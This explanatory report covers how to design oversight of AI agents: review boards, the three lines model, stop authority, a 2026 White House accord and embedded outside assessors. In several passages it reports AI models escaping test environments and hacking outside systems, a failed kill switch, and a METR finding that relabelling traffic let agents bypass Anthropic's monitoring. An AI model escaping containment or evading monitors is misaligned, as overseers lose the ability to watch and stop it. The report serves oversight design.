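Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has a different membership. It examines AI research proposals for risks to society, which ordinary research ethics boards usually leave out because they protect study participants. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year. Researchers submit a statement of the risks and their plans to reduce them, and a university AI institute releases the grant only when the review is complete.

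The panel consisted of academics from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, history and philosophy. At least two members read each proposal, one from the proposal's broad field and one with a complementary perspective. Each gave written comments and privately scored their level of concern from 1 to 5. The panel then met to discuss the most worrying cases.

A panel with this pairing can ask questions that a project team might not. One team wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students engaged long term. The panel pointed out that a system rewarded for retention might focus on students likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team committed to testing the system with diverse groups and designing it for classrooms with a teacher present.

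In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response on all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. In a survey of the researchers with small grants, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

These results are encouraging but weak. Twelve of the 35 researchers did not reply, and if the review influenced none of them, the share falls to about 38%. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and some researchers had applied partly because of the review. The survey measured opinions of the process, not harm. Still, the review has lasted, and *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, by Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, draws on five years of running it.

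The panel had no community members, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation. Because its members were reviewing colleagues' work, they wrote their first comments anonymously, and the chairs handled any further discussion. A company's employees need at least as much protection when they review a project led by someone who may later decide whether to promote them.

### Should the engineers who built the agent have a vote?

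The best case for making the builders full members is about information:

1. An agent's failures often depend on details that only its builders know, such as which credentials it can reach.
2. Other members can't ask about details they have never heard of.
3. Full members read every paper and hear every discussion, so they can correct mistakes that nobody asked them about.
4. The builders should therefore be full members.

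*High-reward, high-risk technologies* (2025) recommends a hospital committee that approves new AI tools before use and includes AI engineers and developers, ethicists, patients, health professionals, administrators and a lawyer. The recommendation doesn't require the engineers or developers to have built the tool under review.

One argument against giving the builders a vote is that they have a stake in the result, since their bonuses, promotions and pride may depend on the release. They also supply most of the evidence, so they would be judging their own work. And because they know the most, other members may defer to them even on how much risk to accept, a question on which engineers have no special authority.

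Only the first three steps of the case for making the builders members hold up. They support letting the builders attend and read the papers, but giving them a vote adds no information. If the builders could only give written evidence, they couldn't correct misunderstandings as they arose. The best arrangement for most organisations is for the builders to attend without a vote and leave before the members decide. Schuett and colleagues likewise suggest inviting non-members when a board lacks the expertise for a decision, for example someone from the technical safety team who can help interpret an outside audit.

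Excluding the builders from the vote works only if another member can judge what they say. If the body has no other engineer, the other members will probably follow the builders' advice anyway. The danger of giving builders a vote also depends on the voting rule. Under a unanimity rule like Michigan Medicine's, they could block a release but not push one through, which makes their vote much less dangerous and gives a worried engineer some real power.

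### A majority independent of whom?

A rule that most members must be independent means little unless it specifies which relationships count against independence. The shop's finance director is independent of the product team but not of the shop's profits. A consultant who helps the shop install agents is an outsider but benefits when the shop uses more of them. An academic may have no connection with the shop but receive research money from the company that develops the model.

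The case for an independent majority runs as follows:

1. When members disagree, the majority decides.
2. Employees who vote against something their managers badly want put their careers at risk.
3. A body with a majority of such employees will therefore tend to give way in exactly the cases where management pushes hardest.
4. So most members should be people whom management cannot punish.

Defenders of internal bodies can answer that an outside majority that can't follow the evidence is independent in name only. Outsiders who attend four meetings a year also lose little if they approve something harmful or block something useful out of caution, while employees have to live with the results. All the voting units at Michigan Medicine are internal, and nothing in its charter suggests that they simply approve whatever comes before them.

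These are good reasons to include employees, but they don't answer the worry about careers. How many independent members a body needs depends on its voting rule. If approval takes *k* votes out of *n*, then

*n* − *k* + 1

members can block it. In a body of seven, four independent members can block a proposal that needs four votes, three can block one that needs five, and one is enough under unanimity. An independent minority can therefore protect people against a bad approval. It can't order an investigation or stop an agent that is already running if those decisions also need a majority. A body with such powers needs either an independent majority or a rule that lets a minority use them.

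For a company like the shop, the most important test is whether members are independent of the product's success. No voting member should report to the product team's manager or receive a bonus that depends on the agent. Most voting members should come from outside the company, because the chief executive can pressure any employee.

### Seats for customers and workers

People affected by an agent can suffer harms that its operator doesn't count. A wrongly refused refund adds nothing to the shop's worst-loss figure and may even look like a saving. A customer who gives up after two refusals leaves little trace in the logs. A shop that only consults its customers can ignore what they say. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026) distinguishes patients who help to design a clinical AI system from patients who help to oversee it in use, and argues that their participation remains only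 consultative unless it has a defined way to influence decisions.

*Rethinking expertise in artificial intelligence ethics for global health* (2025) proposes standing ethics councils in hospitals and health ministries, with seats reserved for the people most affected. These councils could control how AI tools are evaluated, define unacceptable risk, and decide when to pause or retire a tool.

The case for consultation instead of seats also deserves a fair statement:

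1. One customer cannot represent thousands, and nobody elected that customer to do so.
2. A single lay member among specialists may struggle with the papers and say little.
3. A survey, a review of complaints or a panel of 20 customers gives a company better information about what its customers experience.
4. A company should therefore consult widely and leave the seats to specialists.

Mayo Clinic's patient and community board is an example of this approach. According to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, researchers, clinicians and administrators bring their AI projects to the board, and its members share their perceptions and concerns. The board has also developed its own framework for evaluating projects and advises the clinic's leadership.

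Step 1 sets a stricter standard for customers than for anyone else, since nobody objects that the lawyer on an oversight body doesn't represent all lawyers. A customer is there to notice what the others overlook and to insist on an answer. Step 3 is right about information, but good information doesn't help if nobody in the room has a reason to press the point. The shop can also combine the two approaches by consulting a panel of customers and letting the panel nominate the person who fills the seat. That person would then bring more than one individual's experience, and the panel's concerns would reach the vote.

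Workers need a seat of their own because their interests differ from those of customers. Employees with a backlog of claims may welcome a higher refund limit for the agent, or may fear losing their jobs because of it. Workers also see the agent's mistakes first. They should elect their own representative, since a manager might choose someone who won't object. None of the hospital or Stanford evidence compares giving people seats with consulting them, so the case for either still depends on arguments like these.

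### Seven seats for the refund agent

Suppose the shop has grown into a mid-sized company with 400 employees. It could fill a seven-member body like this:

| Seat | Why it exists | What might go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chair: a former airline or railway operations manager from outside the company | To ask how each protection could fail | Nobody has tested the freeze at a weekend |
| Agent engineer from another company, with no stake in this agent | To check the product team's technical claims | Customers can split a claim across three orders |
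| Customer nominated by a customer panel | To raise harms that cost the shop nothing | Customers give up after wrongful refusals |
| Consumer and data protection lawyer who does no other work for the shop | To compare refusals and messages with the law | The agent refuses refunds that customers are legally owed |
| Customer service employee elected by colleagues | To describe how people really work with the agent | Employees approve requests unread at busy times |
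| Internal auditor who reports to the directors | To compare records from separate systems | An update removed the 200-euro cap, and the bank statements show larger refunds |
| Operations manager with no bonus tied to the agent | To explain what a refusal costs and carry out decisions | A new limit requires three extra employees whom nobody hires |

Four members come from outside the company, and none belongs to the product team. The team's manager and lead engineer attend without a vote and leave before the decision. Raising a limit takes five votes, so any three members can block it, and the four outsiders can't approve it without an employee's support. Three members can also order the shop back to the previous limit until the next meeting. The quorum is five and must include the engineer and the customer, or their deputies. Members serve a single three-year term, but some of the first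 members serve shorter terms so that two or three seats fall vacant each year. Removing a member takes five of the other six votes and a written reason unrelated to how that member voted.

The product team's request for a 1,000-euro limit shows what the members contribute. The engineer sees that with that limit a faulty agent could pay out 1,000 euros a minute, and suggests that the agent pause for one minute for every 200 euros it has paid. After a 1,000-euro refund, it would wait five minutes. The agent then can't pay more than 200 euros a minute on average, so a 15-minute fault still costs about 3,000 euros.

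The customer service employee notices a problem that the product team has missed. Five refunds of 1,000 euros use up the daily budget and freeze the agent's account. Employees would then have to handle all the small refunds too, and the backlog might grow. The auditor asks how many of the delayed claims are for less than 400 euros, and most are. The body therefore approves a limit of 400 euros for three months, with the waiting rule. At the customer's request, it also requires the team to check a sample of refusals every week.

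If the body meets four times a year and each of the four outsiders spends two days on each meeting, at 800 euros a day, their fees come to 25,600 euros a year. That is hard to justify for a single agent that can pay out at most 5,000 euros a day. It makes more sense if the same seven people review all the shop's agents, including any that could leak customer data.

### What changes for a hospital and a frontier developer

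A hospital's oversight body needs more than one member with clinical knowledge, because mistakes can injure patients. A doctor and a nurse from the department that will use a tool are likely to notice different problems, but the institutions in Idnay and colleagues' survey tended to leave out nurses, among others. For imaging tools, the British radiologists also recommended medical physicists, whose existing duties suit them to monitoring and quality assurance. A patient should be a voting member. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), a white paper from a surgeons' society, also recommends including patients on each institution's committee, together with clinicians and experts in AI and informatics.

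Outside companies often build the AI that hospitals use. Chang and colleagues report that 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got some of it from the company that supplies their electronic health records. That company's staff should answer the committee's questions and then leave the meeting. Half of the hospitals also used tools they had developed themselves, and in those cases the builder may be a respected doctor whose colleagues sit on the committee. It would help to collect first comments anonymously, as Stanford does, and to have evidence that doesn't come from the builder. Michigan Medicine, for example, can run a new model in the background for six months before its committee decides whether clinicians should use it.

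A small rural hospital may be unable to fill seven seats with qualified people. One of the British radiologists suggested moving governance up to the regional network so that individual trusts can share expertise. A regional committee would be further from the wards, though, and another radiologist warned that directives from above may not match what is useful locally. The committee could reduce this problem by adding a doctor or nurse from the hospital concerned for each decision.

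Technical knowledge and independence are hardest to combine at a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models. Many of the people who understand its newest models work there, used to work there or work for a competitor. A former employee may still own shares, and a competitor's employee has a conflict of interest. The developer should therefore require members of its oversight body to sell any shares in AI companies, or at least publish their holdings and have them abstain from decisions where those holdings matter. The body also needs specialists in areas such as biological weapons and computer security, which the shop can do without.

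The work also takes far more time. If the developer releases a model every two months and each review takes a member three weeks, the member spends 18 weeks a year on reviews. A busy professor can't fit that around teaching, so the developer has to pay for something close to a half-time job and provide staff who can run tests.

Choosing someone to represent the people affected is harder still, because a dangerous model can harm people who have never used it, and a panel of customers would leave them out. The developer could ask public health bodies, consumer groups and trade unions to nominate candidates, and give whoever is chosen the same access to test results as the specialists.

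## How oversight bodies, engineers and safety teams divide the work

An oversight body that meets four times a year can't watch an agent, test a freeze or read through a week of refunds, so it relies on reports from the people who do. Many large companies, especially banks, divide these duties using a scheme called the three lines model.

### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, published the current version in 2020. It sorts people by what they do about a risk:

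- The first line owns the risk. At the shop this is the product team, which runs the refund agent and answers for its mistakes.
- The second line sets standards for the first and challenges its decisions. A safety team or risk officer usually does this.
- The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the other two lines do their jobs and reports to the board of directors.

The product team keeps the agent's daily refunds below 5,000 euros. The safety team decides how the shop calculates its worst possible loss and questions the product team's figures. The auditor triggers the freeze on a dummy account without warning anyone, and tells the directors if the freeze fails.

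The shop's seven-member body fits this scheme awkwardly because it approves limits, which is a management decision, yet one of its voting members is the internal auditor. An auditor who has voted for a limit can hardly judge later whether approving it was sensible. The auditor should therefore abstain from votes on limits.

Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) applies this risk management model to AI companies. Research and product teams form the first line, specialists in areas such as risk and compliance the second, and internal audit the third. Schuett expects this arrangement to reveal risks that nobody covers, make existing precautions more effective, and give directors information about the company that doesn't come from its managers.

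In Anthropic's evaluation incidents, two companies each assumed that a test environment had no internet connection. A list naming an owner for that assumption would at least have shown whose job it was to check.

There is little direct evidence that the three lines model reduces harm. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that it had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred, and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge revenue-earning staff. An organization that adopts the model on paper but puts its most junior employee in the second line can expect similar problems.

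### A safety team that builds safeguards and judges them

The model is easiest to apply when each team does one kind of work, but AI safety teams often do two. The shop's safety engineers may write the check that blocks refunds to suspended accounts and also tell the oversight body how well it works. At a frontier developer, the same researchers may train a model to stay within its scope and design the test for whether it does.

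Such a team belongs in the first line for each safeguard it builds and in the second line for each one it judges. The 2020 version of the model allows companies to blend these two lines, but people may test a safeguard only against the failures they had in mind when they built it. Wang and colleagues' tests of their own AgentSpec rules had this weakness.

The people who build a safeguard should give its testers a list of weaknesses, and the testers should keep their own tests hidden until the safeguard is finished. The testers can then use what the builders know without the builders also deciding whether the safeguard works. There is still a reasonable case for combining the two jobs, since builders know where a safeguard is weak and good engineers may not want a job that is only testing other people's work.

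A company with a dozen safety engineers can split them into two groups that test each other's work. This achieves little if both groups report to a manager who has promised to deliver a safeguard by a set date, so the group testing it needs a different manager. A company with only two safety engineers can have each test the other's work and pay an outsider to test the few safeguards that protect against intolerable losses.

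### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US government and six large companies have agreed on a similar division of work for frontier models. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the companies' leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". That same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta.

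*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long, and one of those pages is signatures. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the accord's wording.

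1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
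4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the teams that run the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The wording about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had got out of their test environments. All six signatories also promised to meet regularly and work out common safety standards.

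The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and needn't publish the findings.

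People close to the accord differ on how much it settles. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety. The accord allows for later laws or regulations.

The accord came without dates. On 3 December, the government's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met the companies to set some. The White House's list has SpaceX in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the timetable:

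| What each company should have done | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to monitor the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engaged an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announced a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Brought minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Convened independent directors to review compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

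The auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against. The board committees should meet by the day the standards are due, when they can check that the standards exist but can hardly tell whether they work. The companies will only "aim" to hold those meetings, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

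The four layers correspond only roughly to the three lines.

| Layer of the accord | Nearest place in the three lines model | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | First line | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
| Internal team | Second line or internal audit | Which of the two it is, and whether it may stop a model |
| External auditor or evaluator | Outside the three lines | How the company chooses the auditor, and who sees the findings |
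| Board committee | The board of directors | What makes a director independent, and what follows if the committee objects |

The internal team's role is the hardest to classify. The team is meant to check that controls work, as an auditor would, and the "internal" auditors mentioned in the fourth layer may be the same people. If the team is internal audit, the accord has no second line, and nobody has the job of telling a product team that its limits are too loose. If it is the second line, nobody inside the company checks its work. The December statement makes the role even harder to classify because both the team and the auditor are now to "monitor model safety", so the auditor would later audit monitoring it had helped to run.

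A company could also comply with all four layers and still have nobody who may halt a model outside working hours. The accord requires the company to fix problems but sets no deadline, and it gives no one stop authority, the recognised power to halt an agent or block its release without the product team's consent.

These gaps are understandable in a one-page text that six competitors had to sign. Companies can fill them in their own rules, and much depends on whether the standards due in January fill them. For example, whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee satisfies the fourth layer depends on what counts as independent and whether the accord accepts a committee of the controlling nonprofit's board.

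### Raising the refund limit to 500 euros

The shop trains no frontier models, so the accord doesn't cover it, but its staff have to divide the same work whenever someone wants to change a limit. Suppose the refund agent's cap is still 200 euros, and the sales team wants to raise it to 500. Customers with claims between those amounts wait up to three days for an employee, and the sales team thinks some then shop elsewhere.

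| Step | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Sales team | Explains the problem and what the delay costs |
| Proposal | Product team | Proposes a limit and takes responsibility for the risk |
| Recalculation | Safety team | Works out the failure envelope from the original records |
| Approval | Oversight body, without the auditor's vote | Approves, refuses or attaches conditions |
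| Change | Payment system administrators | Enter the new limit, which the product team cannot edit |
| Check | Internal auditor | Attempts a refund of 501 euros on a dummy account |
| Review | Safety team | Reports errors to the body and the product team |

The sales team may ask for the change but cannot propose it, because it gains from faster refunds and won't have to repair the agent. If the product manager won't sign, the request is dropped.

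The safety team has to recalculate both parts of the failure envelope, the largest loss and the failure rate. Suppose the body accepts a loss of up to 4,000 euros and a failure rate of up to 1%, with the margins already taken off. At one refund a minute, a faulty agent with a 500-euro cap could exhaust the 5,000-euro budget in ten minutes. The shop needs 15 minutes to stop it, so the worst loss is the full 5,000 euros, which exceeds the limit. The waiting rule from the previous section, a one-minute pause for every 200 euros paid, brings the worst loss back to about 3,000 euros.

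The agent has never decided a claim above 200 euros, so the product team needs new evidence of its failure rate. The team replays the last 600 claims between 200 and 500 euros on a copy of the order system and reports one wrong payment. With one error in 600, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.8%.

The safety team then reads the replay log and finds a second error. The agent had refunded the full price of a camera that was returned without its lens, and the product team had blamed a warehouse mistake. With two errors in 600, the upper bound on the error rate rises to just over 1%, and the proposal fails the second test.

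The two teams agree on a single extension of 200 older claims, which the safety team selects. The agent handles all of them correctly, which makes the total two errors in 800 and brings the bound back below 0.8%. This is a little generous, because adding cases after a failed test gives a second chance to pass by luck. To limit this, the teams agree on the extension beforehand and allow only one.

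Old claims are also an imperfect guide to new ones, because customers wrote them for employees, and someone planning to cheat may behave differently once software decides. The body therefore approves the new cap for only three months, on the condition that the waiting rule applies. Before the cap takes effect, the safety team tells customer service, the finance department and whoever answers alarms at night.

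The approval also includes a condition for reversing it. The shop gets about six claims of this size a day, or 540 in three months. If a fourth claim among them is paid wrongly, the cap returns to 200 euros at once, without a vote.

| True failure rate | Errors expected in 540 claims | Chance of at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25%, as in the replay | 1.35 | 5% |
| 1% | 5.4 | 79% |
| 2% | 10.8 | 99% |

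A trigger of two errors would catch a bad agent sooner, but it would also reverse the decision about 39% of the time if the agent were as good as the replay suggested. The body should set the trigger before the trial starts, because afterwards the product team will have an explanation for every error, and some of these will be good.

The cap should also go back to 200 euros if a test of the freeze fails, which would undermine the worst-loss figure, or if the model is updated, which would undermine the replay. It should stay there until the safety team has repeated the work.

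### An emergency stop at night

Most decisions about limits can wait for a meeting, but someone has to respond to a fault before then. Suppose the shop's warehouse runs overnight, and its shift supervisor has an hour's training and a button that freezes the agent's account.

1. At 02:12 on a Sunday, a database update marks every expected return as received. The agent starts to refund goods that customers still have at home. Every payment complies with its limits.
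2. At 02:22 the agent has paid out 2,000 euros in ten minutes, and an alarm reaches the supervisor's phone.
3. The supervisor looks for two of the returned parcels, finds neither, and freezes the account at 02:27. About 3,000 euros have gone.
4. At 02:30 the supervisor calls the product team's engineer on duty, who begins to look for the cause.
5. Employees take over the open cases in the morning. The safety team sends the chair of the oversight body a short account by nine o'clock.
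6. The engineer corrects the database. Someone from the safety team checks the correction, and the two of them restart the agent together.

The supervisor didn't need permission or an explanation of the fault to stop the agent. One person can stop it, but restarting it takes two, one of them from outside the product team. Restarting should have the stricter rule because a mistaken restart can repeat the loss, while a mistaken stop delays some refunds until morning.

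If the supervisor had been asleep, the payment system would have automatically frozen the account at 02:27, five minutes after an unanswered alarm. The supervisor therefore contributes mainly by dismissing false alarms and by stopping the agent when there is no alarm, for instance after a customer calls about a strange message.

The oversight body decided beforehand who could press the stop button, and it plays no part that night. At its next meeting, it reviews whether the stop was right and whether 15 minutes is still fast enough. The button also needs regular tests. In September 2026, a TechSpot headline reported that OpenAI had paused training after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed.

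### Why people outside the product team should hold stop authority

The product team could keep the button for itself, and its engineers would understand the alarm better than a warehouse supervisor. The argument for also giving it to somebody else runs as follows:

1. An agent can do serious harm before a committee can meet or a manager can be persuaded.
2. Somebody on duty must therefore be able to stop it alone.
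3. A stop costs the product team a missed target and an awkward morning, while much of the harm from continuing falls on customers or other departments.
4. People who bear the cost of stopping but little of the cost of continuing will tend to wait too long, even if they are honest.
5. At least one person with stop authority should therefore be outside the product team and not depend on it for pay or promotion.

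Step 4 describes a tendency, and some engineers will stop their own agent at the first doubt. A company can weaken step 3 by charging the losses to the product team's budget. But charging the team can't make up for a customer's leaked address, so the argument still holds for the worst failures.

One objection is cost, both of the people on duty and of the stops themselves. The shop avoids most of the first by using a supervisor who is there anyway. For the second, let *q* be the probability that an alarm is real, *D* the further loss that a stop prevents, and *C* the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile when

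*q* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

At 02:22 the agent can still lose the 3,000 euros left in its budget. If a needless stop at that hour costs 100 euros in extra work and annoyed customers, the supervisor should stop the agent whenever the probability that a stop is needed exceeds 100/3,100, or about 3%. On a busy afternoon a needless stop might cost 2,000 euros, which raises the threshold to 40%, so the same alarm justifies a few minutes of checking before stopping the agent.

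False alarms are therefore a smaller problem at night than they seem. Even an alarm from the poor monitor in the earlier example, where only one alarm in 23 was real, would justify a stop. False alarms do more damage over time, because a supervisor whose last ten stops were all needless may hesitate over the eleventh. The shop should publish the threshold and judge each stop by what the supervisor knew at the time. It should lower the false-alarm rate by improving the monitor, never by blaming the person who pressed the button.

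A more serious worry is that engineers may stop looking for reasons to halt the agent if someone else is responsible for halting it. Schuett and colleagues raised a similar concern about teams that rely on an ethics board's risk assessments. An outsider may also halt an agent at a bad moment, as with the half-finished database migration.

The product team should therefore keep its own authority to stop the agent and do all the repairs. Its engineers also write the procedure that brings the agent to a safe state, so the supervisor decides only when to use it. This only partly answers the objection, since no rule can make engineers care about a failure that someone else will catch. Companies could check for this effect by recording who stops each agent. If outsiders stop an agent every month and the product team never does, the engineers have probably stopped watching it.

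### The independent technical authority proposed after Columbia

NASA's loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows the risk of letting the people who have to keep a schedule also decide which deviations are acceptable. During launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

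Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, although the design requirements didn't allow it. Because those shuttles had returned safely, managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. During Columbia's flight, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, without success. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule is to prove that it is safe.

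The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, maintain the hazard analyses and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

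Raising the shop's cap from 200 to 500 euros is a kind of waiver. The proposal would have passed if the product team had decided whether the camera without its lens counted as an anomaly. The safety team could overrule the product team only because it had the log and its approval mattered. If the product manager had also controlled the safety team's budget, the safety engineers might not have counted the camera as an anomaly.

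The proposed technical authority had broader powers than the supervisor with a stop button. The supervisor can interrupt an agent that is already doing harm, while the technical authority can refuse the change that would make the harm possible. A developer of frontier models needs both, since stopping an agent can't recall model weights that the company has already published.

The parallel is limited because Shuttle engineers had drawings, material tests and a design that changed slowly. An agent's behaviour can change with every new model, so an AI authority would have to renew its judgements much more often. An authority independent of the schedule also has one less reason to be quick. If it takes four months to approve a harmless change, it will push teams towards unregistered agents.

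NASA first gave the role to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists, and later moved much of the work into the engineering departments of its field centres. This brought the authority closer to the hardware while keeping it separate from each programme's managers. That separation is the essential part, and a small company can copy it cheaply by paying its one or two safety engineers from the finance department's budget and letting the oversight body set their pay.

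### Depending on information from the people under oversight

All of these arrangements fail if the people who decide get the wrong information. The oversight body would have approved the 500-euro cap on the basis of one error in 600, because the product team had classified the second error in a way that suited the proposal. This would have happened without anyone lying.

A more serious case may have occurred at OpenAI. According to a New York Times report described by Basu, executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. Duball adds that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. These are newspaper accounts of one side's documents, but if they are accurate, somebody in the company knew about the danger and this didn't change the decision.

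Direct reporting lines are one remedy. The head of the safety team should send findings to the oversight body without a manager editing them, and should meet its chair regularly with no managers present. The company should also need the body's consent to dismiss the head of the safety team. The accord partly provides for this, since the board committee receives reports from the control teams and the auditors. But even in a direct report, the writer may include only what they think the readers want to know.

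To help with that, the shop's body could have an engineer of its choosing read the agent's logs in a copy that the product team can't alter. If 5% of the cases marked "correct" were really errors, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% were errors, a sample of 60 would include none of them more than half the time, and the engineer would need about 300 cases for the same 95% chance.

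Random samples also often miss rare disasters, so the engineer should read every refund near the cap and every case where an employee overruled the agent. None of this helps with events the software never recorded. Comparing the log with the bank statements would reveal a payment missing from the log, but there may be no second record of what the agent told a customer.

Logs won't show that an engineer thinks the next version is unsafe, so employees also need to be able to disagree without risking their jobs. The company could require every proposal to include the strongest objection from within the product team, and have the oversight body's chair ask the presenters to say who disagreed and why. Anyone should be able to write to the chair directly, and the oversight body should answer in writing, even if it decides to accept the risk.

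Anonymous reporting does not always hide who raised a concern. If only two engineers know that the agent can reach a certain credential, a warning about that credential narrows the possible writers to two. The organization therefore has to protect employees whose identities can be guessed. It could let the oversight body review any dismissal, transfer or lost bonus in the year after an employee raises a concern, and require the manager to show an unrelated reason for it.

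Such a review also matters to colleagues, who will infer from any dismissal what happens to critics. Korbak, Wang and Balesni believe colleagues did this at OpenAI. A body that hears no objections for a year shouldn't assume there were none. Its members could spend an afternoon with the employees who handle the agent's refused claims and ask what they have stopped bothering to report.

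## Outside assessors and what makes them independent

An outside assessor is an auditor or evaluator from another organisation who tests whether a company's controls work and reports the result. The company's own safety team could run many of the same tests, but the company pays its salaries, and a board committee sees mostly what the staff send it. Employees who no longer report problems to their managers may still talk to an outsider. An outside assessor can also publish its findings and compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which they would have been unlikely to give one another.

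One of METR's tests shows that a newcomer can find flaws in a company's monitoring. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around some of the software with which Anthropic monitors its own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, and that changing a single setting altered the label, so an agent's work could bypass monitoring entirely. Anthropic fixed another flaw, which had left some agents' calls unmonitored, within 24 hours of METR finding it.

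METR thought the labelling flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so someone testing a finished model from outside would probably have missed it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about the OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems, because the break-in happened long before any release. Apollo carries out such assessments and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing isn't in dispute. Assessors therefore have to work for another organisation but have access inside the developer, and that access puts their independence at risk.

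### Four meanings of "independent"

Suppose the shop hires a firm to assess its refund agent and calls the firm independent. This could mean four different things.

- **Free of payment.** The firm's income doesn't depend on the shop, or at least not on what the firm concludes.
- **Free to choose the questions.** The firm decides what to test.
- **Free to see the evidence.** The firm can read any log, try any control and talk to any employee.
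- **Free to publish.** The shop can't stop or rewrite the report.

An assessor can have three of these freedoms and still be of little use. A university team that takes no money may find nothing wrong if the product team picks the 200 log entries it reads. A firm with access to every log will miss a customer who splits a claim across three orders if its contract covers only single refunds. A firm bound by a confidentiality clause may help the shop by finding a missing cap, but it can't tell customers about it.

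Payment gets the most attention, perhaps because it is easiest to check. It may matter least of the four, provided the fee is fixed in advance. Companies pay their financial auditors too, and the fee itself is less of a danger than the auditor's hope for next year's contract. An unpaid assessor can also hope to be invited back or offered a job.

### Current arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR was already investigating the company's evaluation incidents. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

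A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Embedded assessors work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems, staff and documents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one assessor's terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes terms for the other three in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

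Transluce is the clearest about payment. It takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Anthropic's rule is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. People who work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's laptops do depend on it for workspace and equipment, but that is hard to avoid if the evidence has to stay in the building.

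The arrangements differ more on the other three points. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

| Arrangement | Questions | Evidence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | A broad role covering safety practices, incidents and alignment | Access similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can redact |
| METR at OpenAI | METR sets priorities within one large training run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test runs, and monitoring records from that run | Subject to OpenAI's rules on publication and disclosure periods |
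| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed claims about whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and talks with researchers | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI decides on requests for more | One report, with redactions and without results on internal-only models |
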